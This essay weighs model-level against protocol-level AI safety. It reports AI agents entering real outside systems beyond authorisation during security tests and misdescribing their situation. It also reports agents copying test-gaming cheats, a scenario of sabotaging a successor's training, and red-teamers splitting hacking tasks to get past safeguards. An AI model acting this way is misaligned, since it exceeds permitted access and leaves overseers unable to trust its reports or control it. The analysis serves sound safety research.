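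The argument became more pressing in 2026, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic got into outside computer systems during tests. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) argue that alignment, meaning training a model to act as its developers intend, can't prevent such incidents alone. They put more weight on control, meaning security measures that limit what an agent can do, and are cautiously optimistic that it can keep pace with better models if companies invest enough. They admit they were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, November 2026) calls for a broad portfolio of defences, of which alignment is only one. In *The Solution to AI’s Alignment Problem is Precise Guardrails*, Dhar and Sedoc (2026) also favour guardrails on use, because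 they think hard guarantees from the technology are practically impossible.

The best-known opposing view comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* forecast. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* replies to a 2025 essay by Narayanan and Kapoor and disputes, among other things, that control is enough without alignment. The disagreement is largely about whether outside limits will still hold when models become much better at finding gaps in them. Trials of question sequences and checklists can't settle this, because the models in them had no reason to look for gaps.

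### Users who don't cooperate

The trials in medicine, law and education mostly rest on the assumptions that the user cooperates, each decision is independent of the others, a person can judge the advice, and the model is sometimes wrong but doesn't pursue goals that conflict with the user's.

Users can fail to cooperate without meaning any harm. An impatient person can tap "no" to ten compulsory questions without reading them, and a clinician can acknowledge one of Penda Health's red alerts just as quickly. The log would still show full compliance, as with Ontario's surgical checklists.

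People can also abandon a protocol. Most of the robotics students who had to use a structured prompting form wanted ordinary ChatGPT afterwards, and in the food-aid study a smaller share of people finished with a scaffold than with open chat. In the invented headache example, suppose a structured protocol raises right decisions from 60% to 80% among people who stay with it. If a quarter of users switch to a tool with which only 50% decide correctly, the overall figure is 72.5%, and the gain shrinks from 20 points to 12.5. A trial that pays people to finish, or analyses only those who do, would miss much of that loss.

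A compulsory protocol works best where the user has no easy alternative, as in a clinic's own record system or a supervised classroom, and less well for members of the public with phones, who always have one.

### Long tasks with nobody watching

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models gained access to other organisations' real systems during security tests. In each test, a model had to find a hidden piece of information on a practice target. It was told that it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected. In each run, a single model worked for about 10 to 34 hours with no person taking part.

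A medical trial usually tests one piece of advice and one decision, whereas these models took more than a thousand actions in a run. A check at the start covers few of those actions. Ramesh (2026), in *When the sandbox won't hold*, reports a similar criticism of OpenAI by Daniel Alabi, an engineer at the University of Illinois. Alabi thinks developers should reassess a long task whenever the model gains a new ability. The same problem can arise on a smaller scale when a patient answers a chatbot's headache questions on Monday and returns to the same chat on Wednesday with a stiff neck, because the earlier answers are no longer enough.

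A model can become less likely to follow even a clear rule as it continues working. Anthropic replayed the most serious incident, which involved Claude Mythos 5, from points close to harmful actions and added a reminder to deal only with the systems named in the task. The model stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% of the time when the reminder came three turns earlier.

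The incidents also show how hard it can be to judge a model's account of what it is doing. Mythos 5 kept describing its surroundings as a simulation. In July, Anthropic's staff largely accepted this and described the first three incidents as closer to operational failures, but they later concluded that they had relied too much on what the model said. When separate copies of Mythos 5 were shown each piece of evidence on its own, they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised about 1% of it as real. Specialists with complete records needed weeks to correct their first reading, so a protocol that leaves the final decision to a clinician with a few minutes per case can't rely on the clinician to notice biased reasoning.

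Anthropic found no sign that the models had goals beyond the exercise or tried to hide what they did. But they pursued the exercise recklessly, which was enough to put them in conflict with what their developer wanted. A handoff rule that relies on such a model to report a problem is weak. When Mythos 5 admitted some chance of real harm and the researchers asked why it was continuing, it retreated from the admission in 56% of cases and stopped or scaled back in only 7%.

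Asking a more specific question sometimes helped. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. When asked whether it had authorisation, it said yes 75% of the time, but when asked who had granted the authorisation and whether it covered a real company's live system, it conceded every time that its actions were not permitted. The model rarely raised this question itself, so someone else had to ask it.

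### What each repair would have prevented

Anthropic tested several repairs by editing and replaying the records, or by running models in simulated versions of the exercise.

| Repair | Where Anthropic tried it | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cut off internet access | Not tested | Anthropic believes none of the four incidents would have happened |
| Put a notice on the outside system that access is not permitted | Replays with Opus 4.7 | Share of replays with any action against the system fell from 69% to 23%, mostly reading |
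| Have the operator prohibit access | Replays with Opus 4.7 | No further action against the system |
| Let the model abandon a broken task without penalty | Replays with an internal research model | It always gave up soon after its target went offline, but only 40% of the time at a later point |
| Use a newer model | Simulated exercise | Runs with a severely harmful action fell from 82% with Mythos 5 to 31% with Opus 5 and 33% with Mythos 5.1 |

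Cutting off the internet is the most complete repair, and it counts as a change of protocol because the model's weights stay the same. But it limits what the model can reach, not how the model and a person exchange information, and it isn't an option when the work needs the internet. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. The testers had deliberately given it access, so correcting a configuration mistake would not have prevented those actions.

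The option to give up would have suited two of the four incidents best, because in both the model had lost its target. In one of them, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 already had a command to end its task and tried to use it, but the command failed because of another configuration mistake. The model then entered an outside system, and it tried seven more times to give up over the rest of the run. A working exit might well have prevented that incident with the same model.

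The two newer models did far less harm than Mythos 5 in the simulated exercise, but newer models were not always safer. The older Opus 4.7 took a severely harmful action in only 22% of runs, and in replays of the research model's incident, Opus 5 held back less often than the original model had. The two newer models also took severely harmful actions in about a third of simulated runs, which is far too often to rely on them. That rate isn't an estimate for ordinary use, because the simulation was designed to draw out bad behaviour and the models were right when they concluded that it wasn't real. The replays began partway through another run, so the model may simply have continued what it found there. Anthropic was also assessing its own products, although it has commissioned the evaluator METR to investigate independently.

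The faults in the model and the faults around it both arose because developers, like users, drop safety steps that get in the way. Anthropic had trained a version of Mythos 5 with extra exercises that rewarded it for accepting failure when a task was impossible. It released a version without them, partly because employees found that version more usable and the safety tests showed little difference. It now regards this as a mistake. Anthropic also had filters that would have blocked the three incidents it studied closely, but it leaves them off in security tests because they flag too much of the intended work.

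### When AI agents copy each other

Companies increasingly have several AI agents work on the same project, where each can read the others' work. The usual safeguard is an acceptance rule, under which a test or a reviewer accepts good work and rejects the rest. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) used 17 experiments with 20,111 agents to examine what happens to such a rule when agents influence one another.

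Each agent had to solve a programming problem that included a faulty test, which correct code always failed. An honest agent could submit correct code anyway or report the fault, while a cheating agent wrote code just to pass the test, which the instructions forbade. Of the agents working alone, 7% cheated. Among agents in teams with a shared record of earlier work, 94% of those that saw a teammate's successful cheat also cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

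Some of this comes from a bad test, and a better test would fix it. But Vaid also replaced the automatic labels with an AI reviewer that read the code. The reviewer let through only 1 of 172 cheats, which is almost perfect by the usual measure, but 59 of the 172 agents (34%) who then saw the cheats also cheated. This figure can't be compared directly with the 7% for lone agents, because the two come from different experiments. One likely reason they cheated is that a rejected cheat still shows the next agent how to pass a test that no honest solution can pass. Vaid didn't test whether deleting rejected work from the record would solve the problem.

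The effect of other rules depended heavily on their timing. When an honest agent warned the team about the faulty test, 20% of agents cheated if the cheat had no label, but 82% did if the record had already marked it as accepted. Correcting the record afterwards helped only partly. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. Handing the work to a new agent was more effective. On a new problem in the same conversation, 70% of agents who had seen an accepted cheat cheated again, against 32% of those who had not seen one. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the gap nearly disappeared (39% against 32%).

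The choice of model mattered at least as much as these rules. A single accepted cheat raised cheating from 9% to 86% with GPT-4.1 and from 17% to 58% with GPT-5.6 Terra, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. This is weak evidence about Anthropic's models in general, since Vaid tested only one and cites another study in which an earlier Claude model copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. Vaid also planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and used only programming problems with one faulty test, so the results don't show how often cheating would start or spread in a working company. To find out, a company would have to test its chosen model in the team of agents it plans to use, with the same shared record and acceptance rule.

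## Where should AI companies put their safety effort?

In July 2025, OpenAI came close to saying that the interaction protocol does more for safety than the model. "Model performance is no longer the limiting factor", it wrote in *Pioneering an AI clinical copilot with Penda Health* (2025), which describes Kenyan clinics where clinicians made fewer errors with AI Consult. But OpenAI and Penda also list a capable model as one of three requirements for success, along with a tool that fits the clinic's routine and active help for clinicians in using it. OpenAI seems to think that a good model is necessary and that models are now good enough.

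The Penda study can't show that, because it didn't test a stronger model. Better ones already existed. OpenAI points out that scores on HealthBench, its benchmark of health conversations, doubled between GPT-4o and the later o3. OpenAI also sells the model, so it has an interest in saying that the remaining work lies elsewhere.

The evidence that local work was necessary is better. In the first month, AI Consult raised alerts about missing blood pressure readings for children, although Penda doesn't routinely take them. A stronger model would probably have raised the same alerts until somebody told it about the clinics' practice.

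### Safety measures in the product

The main companies already do some safety work outside the model's weights. OpenAI has a separate health product, ChatGPT Health. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic offer study modes, which have raised test scores in some trials, though most of those trials had no plain-chat group for comparison. For people in crisis, OpenAI routes sensitive conversations to safer models and displays helplines. It also lets parents link their account to a teenager's and be alerted if its systems detect signs of acute distress. Anthropic shows helplines on claude.ai, its consumer site, when a classifier (a smaller model that screens conversations) detects a risk of suicide or self-harm.

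The crisis measures are handoff rules, and they can fail in the same way as any other alert. In Ramaswamy and colleagues' independent test of ChatGPT Health, crisis messages appeared unpredictably, and were more likely to appear when the person described no specific method of suicide than when they described one. The companies don't appear to have published how many of the people shown a helpline contact it, which is the most important figure here.

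The clearest measurement of a product-side change comes from a system card, the document a company publishes about a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 compares each model without any system prompt and with the claude.ai system prompt. The first pair of columns shows the share of harmful requests that the model declined or safely redirected. The second pair shows the share of longer conversations about child safety in which it behaved appropriately throughout.

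| Model | Harmful requests, no prompt | Harmful requests, claude.ai prompt | Child safety, no prompt | Child safety, claude.ai prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 94.67% | 99.53% | 84% | 100% |
| Opus 5 | 96.34% | 98.54% | 86% | 99% |
| Sonnet 5 | 96.67% | 99.20% | 88% | 96% |
| Fable 5 | 96.94% | 99.54% | 88% | 98% |

On harmful requests, the system prompt added between 2.2 and 4.9 points, while the four models were at most 2.3 points apart without it. On child safety, the prompt added 8 to 16 points and the models were 4 points apart. Upgrading from Fable 5 to Fable 5.1 made the results slightly worse without the prompt, and with the prompt it barely changed the results on harmful requests. Because the system prompt is part of the protocol, these figures favour the claim that the protocol does more for safety than the model.

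These results cover only a narrow kind of safety. The tests measure whether a model refuses to help with something harmful, so a model could score 100% while giving poor advice about a headache. All four models come from one company and are within about a year of each other in ability, which keeps the differences between them small. The grading was also deliberately strict. Most of Fable 5.1's shortfall against Opus 5 concerned illegal drugs. In one case it refused to name an injection dose but then explained how to make an injection safer, which a drug charity might consider the right answer. Some of the prompt's apparent gain may therefore come from withholding advice that would have protected someone. The prompt also raised Fable 5.1's refusal rate on harmless requests from zero to 0.34%.

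### Who takes part in the tests

Companies do publish tests with human participants, but these mainly examine whether a model could help people cause serious harm. Uplift trials compare how well people complete a task with and without a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview lists two such trials, both on biology.

For Mythos 5.1, experts in chemical and biological defence worked with the model and rated how much it helped. In a separate exercise, Anthropic paired five biologists with specialists in using LLMs and gave them 16 hours to plan a defence against an engineered crop disease. Graders couldn't reliably tell the plans of plant specialists from those of general microbiologists. Seven of nine participants thought the task would have been impossible without the model, but no group tried it without a model.

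These exercises revealed a problem also seen in the Oxford trial. Some of the yields and doses the model gave proved to be guesses. Users who knew how to challenge its recommendations tended to catch such errors, while others relied on them. Some of this may be specific to the version of the model used, which had its usual refusals removed.

*Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes results from larger exercises with the next model, Mythos 5.2. There were two scenarios with 16 participants each, one about viruses that infect bacteria and the other about rare-earth elements. Thirteen participants in the first and 14 in the second said they couldn't have finished in 16 hours without the model. Teams also had significant operational problems, which Anthropic attributed partly to the product and its tools. The results therefore reflect the interface as well as the model's capability, which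 the study was designed to measure.

The Mythos 5.1 card is more than 200 pages long, and its section on human-run evaluations takes up about two of them. People also tried to break the model's safeguards, but most of the remaining tests involve the model alone or another model playing the user. In the multi-turn safety tests, including those on suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the user's messages from a specification by Anthropic's policy experts. This is a sensible way to test thousands of replies, but it can't show what a frightened person would do after reading them. In the Oxford trial, simulated patients were poor predictors of real ones.

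Anthropic recognises this limit elsewhere in the card. A version of the model without safety training reached one of the company's thresholds for concern on a test of running covert influence campaigns. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated. The same caution should apply to reassuring results.

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 has a similar structure and compares the model's results on child safety and mental health with those of Opus 5. OpenAI's outside testing has concentrated on severe risks. According to its *Strengthening safety with external testing*, outside organisations assessed GPT-5 on long autonomous tasks, deception, cyberattacks and the planning of laboratory work. Google has run several trials with patients and students, but published them as research on particular products. The safety frameworks of all three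 companies focus on dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and the automation of AI research, and none sets a limit on how often ordinary users may make a dangerous decision.

### What the outside assessors examine

In autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI both began letting outside assessors work inside their companies. None of the assessments the companies have announced is a study of how the public uses their models.

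| Assessor | Company | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Anthropic | Risk assessments, including how far AI speeds up AI research |
| Accenture | Anthropic | Attacks on models, alignment and safeguards |
| Apollo Research | OpenAI | Whether models work against their developers, and whether anyone would notice |
| METR | OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run, and monitoring |
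| Goodfire | OpenAI | The inner workings of models during training |
| Transluce | OpenAI | The quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests |

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio, which specialises in biological risks. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the first product of its access, concerns the speed of research inside the company. METR's test of Mythos 5.2 before its release also concerns that speed, and was based on the model's ability to do AI research (METR, 2026).

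OpenAI deliberately focused its first assessments on models "during training and internal use", according to a company explanation quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes them as a pilot, so later phases could be broader. The pilots are also small. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces six people for four months, and Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes six weeks of work.

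Companies can defend focusing on the model because nobody outside a company can inspect its training runs, whereas the Oxford researchers needed no special access to study how people use a chatbot. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* recommends starting with the monitoring of internal AI agents, the security controls on them, and model alignment, all of which require someone inside the company. However, some evidence about users is just as hard for outsiders to get, because only the company can randomise a change in its live product or see how conversations went afterwards.

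No company appears to publish how it divides safety spending between models and protocols. The nearest public figure comes from Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for independent evaluation. Some of that money could fund studies of users, since Accenture knows how businesses work with AI, but the work announced so far is on models and their safeguards.

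### The case for moving effort to protocols

The best argument for spending more on protocols is that companies seem to be missing failures they could find fairly cheaply. Exam questions and simulated patients would not have shown how little the chatbots in the Oxford trial helped users, and a satisfaction survey would have missed the harm to learning in Turkey. A company that relies on these methods can release a series of better models without learning whether its users make better decisions.

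A company can also rewrite a system prompt in a day and withdraw it the next, whereas retraining takes longer and can make other behaviour worse, as happened on several measures in the model comparisons. The claude.ai results suggest that the gains from changing the prompt can be large where the model's default behaviour is weakest.

Getting the benefit of a cheap change can still be expensive. Penda's prompt cost little, but its coaching took the time of respected colleagues and managers. An estimate of a protocol's cost should include those hours, but nobody has published one that does.

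### The case against

A change to the weights reaches everyone who uses the model, including people using products its developer has never seen. Fable 5.1's score of 99.53% applies only to people on claude.ai. A company that builds its own app on the same model starts closer to 94.67%, although Anthropic applies other safeguards in production that the test left out. Retraining also produced the largest measured gains in conversations about psychosis and self-harm, where the reply itself can cause harm.

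This objection is weaker for the developer's own app, because a new default prompt in ChatGPT also reaches all of its users at once. It is much stronger for hospitals, courts and schools, which control their own procedures. OpenAI can't decide who coaches a clinician in Nairobi or whether a court clerk has ten minutes for a case. These protocols also need upkeep. A new model might interpret the examples behind Penda's alert colours differently, so someone would have to check the thresholds after each upgrade.

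The other serious objection is that the worst outcomes may not depend on a user's decision. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) warns that some of the most severe risks may arise inside AI companies before a model's release, for example if a misaligned model sabotages the training of its successor. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) judges catastrophic harm from misalignment more likely in the company's own use of its models than in customers' use. The report also raised the overall rating of that risk from "very low" to "low" because the security-test incidents had made Anthropic less certain.

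Apollo Research adds that many risks depend as much on the procedures and controls around a model as on the model itself. This supports work on monitoring and permissions, which are also outside the model's weights but differ from the questions and displays tested in clinics.

Deliberate misuse is also hard to prevent by asking users questions. Testers hired to attack Fable 5.1 split hacking tasks into requests that each looked defensive or educational. In four sessions they produced a working attack, though a less capable model supplied the critical steps each time. Anthropic expects weaker models could do about as well unaided, so the harm may be small. Asking the testers what the code was for would still have achieved little, because they would have lied.

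These objections are good reasons not to fund protocol work by cutting research on alignment, monitoring or security. They are weaker against moving money within the budget for ordinary users' safety. A company that already pays to test its models on medical benchmarks could spend some of that money on trials with people instead, and lose little protection against a rogue model. The spending claim is most convincing in this limited form, but it still rests on judgement, because nobody has measured what an extra million dollars would achieve if spent on the protocol or on the model.

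### Who can change what

| | What they control | What they can't easily control |
|---|---|---|
| Model developer | Weights, default behaviour, usage rules | How other companies' products present the answer |
| Company that builds the product | System prompt, compulsory questions, display, referrals | Whether staff have time to check the advice |
| Hospital, court or school | Training, staffing, who makes the final decision | Faults in the model |
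| Regulator | Minimum duties and the evidence companies must supply | Daily use |

One organisation often has several of these roles. OpenAI trains the model and builds ChatGPT, so it is responsible if the display is unhelpful. Penda built the product and ran the clinics, which probably helped it correct its alerts quickly. A hospital that buys a finished tool may have to wait for the vendor to fix it.

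Developers can pass some duties to customers by contract. Anthropic limits claude.ai to adults but allows business customers to serve children if they add further safeguards. How well this works depends on whether anyone checks that customers comply. A developer could also help with the local work directly, as OpenAI did when it gave Penda money and advice.

### What regulators require

The EU AI Act comes closest to regulating the interaction itself. Article 14 requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, disregard or override its output, and stop it. Institutions that use such a system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

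The high-risk list includes AI that helps judges interpret facts and law, assesses students, or triages emergency patients. A general chatbot that answers a home user's question about a headache probably isn't on the list unless its maker intends it for triage.

These duties are not yet in force. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's own list, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already covers.

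Article 14 concerns what overseers can do, so a provider might try to comply by adding an override button and a training slide about automation bias. The health workers in Nigeria could ignore any recommendation, yet they followed good and bad ones almost equally often. For stronger evidence, regulators could ask providers to plant errors in a trial and report how many the overseers caught. The postponement leaves time to write such a test into the technical standards.

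Under a 2016 US law, some decision-support software for health professionals doesn't count as a medical device, so the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't review it. Among other conditions, the software must not analyse medical images, and it must let professionals examine the basis of its recommendations so that they don't rely primarily on it. The FDA's guidance long favoured tools that offer several options over those that give one specific answer. Since January 2026, the FDA has generally not enforced the device rules against a tool that gives a single recommendation when only one is clinically appropriate.

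The evidence on advice formats raises doubts about both parts of this approach. Being able to check an answer doesn't ensure that a doctor checks it well. In the dermatology experiment by Chanda and colleagues, when doctors abandoned a correct answer, there was usually a source that seemed to support the AI. A list of options isn't necessarily safer than a single answer, since the radiologists in Spitzer's experiment followed wrong advice far more often when it came as a list of five. That was a single small experiment that used an old model and scans, which the exemption excludes. But the FDA could reasonably ask companies to show which format leads to fewer errors, instead of assuming it from the design.

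The exemption doesn't cover advice to patients. OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, and the FDA decides whether a product is a device largely by its intended use. The man with the headache may still use it for diagnosis or treatment.

### Steps a company could take now

Companies could publish safety results separately for each protocol, as Anthropic already does for its models with and without the claude.ai prompt. This would take almost no extra work, because they have to run the tests anyway. Business customers could then see how much of a good score depends on a prompt they don't have. Anthropic could also offer those customers a tested default safety prompt that they could adapt. The table of refusal results, which is the evidence for this, is good evidence about harmful requests but has little bearing on medical or legal advice.

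Trials with users before a release would be more informative, and companies already know how to run uplift trials. By the earlier rough calculation, 250 people making one decision each could reveal a protocol effect of 15 points, though smaller effects would need many more. Time is a bigger obstacle than recruitment. Data collection for the Oxford trial took about three months, while Anthropic published the system cards for Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 three weeks apart. Waiting for a full trial of each new model would also delay upgrades that make users safer. A company could instead test each major change to its health product thoroughly and run only a short check with people when it replaces the underlying model.

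Default question sequences for a few high-risk topics are worth testing next, but it is too early to impose them everywhere. The questions that are most dangerous to omit probably have to be fixed in advance, since a model given a general instruction to ask first still missed the diabetes in Hua and colleagues' vomiting case. No trial has yet shown that such a sequence leads more members of the public to seek emergency care than open chat with the same model. OpenAI has enough ChatGPT users to find out quickly by randomising the sequence among those who consent and asking them a day later what they did. It should also count the people who close the app at the second question, because they may then get their advice from a product that asks no questions.
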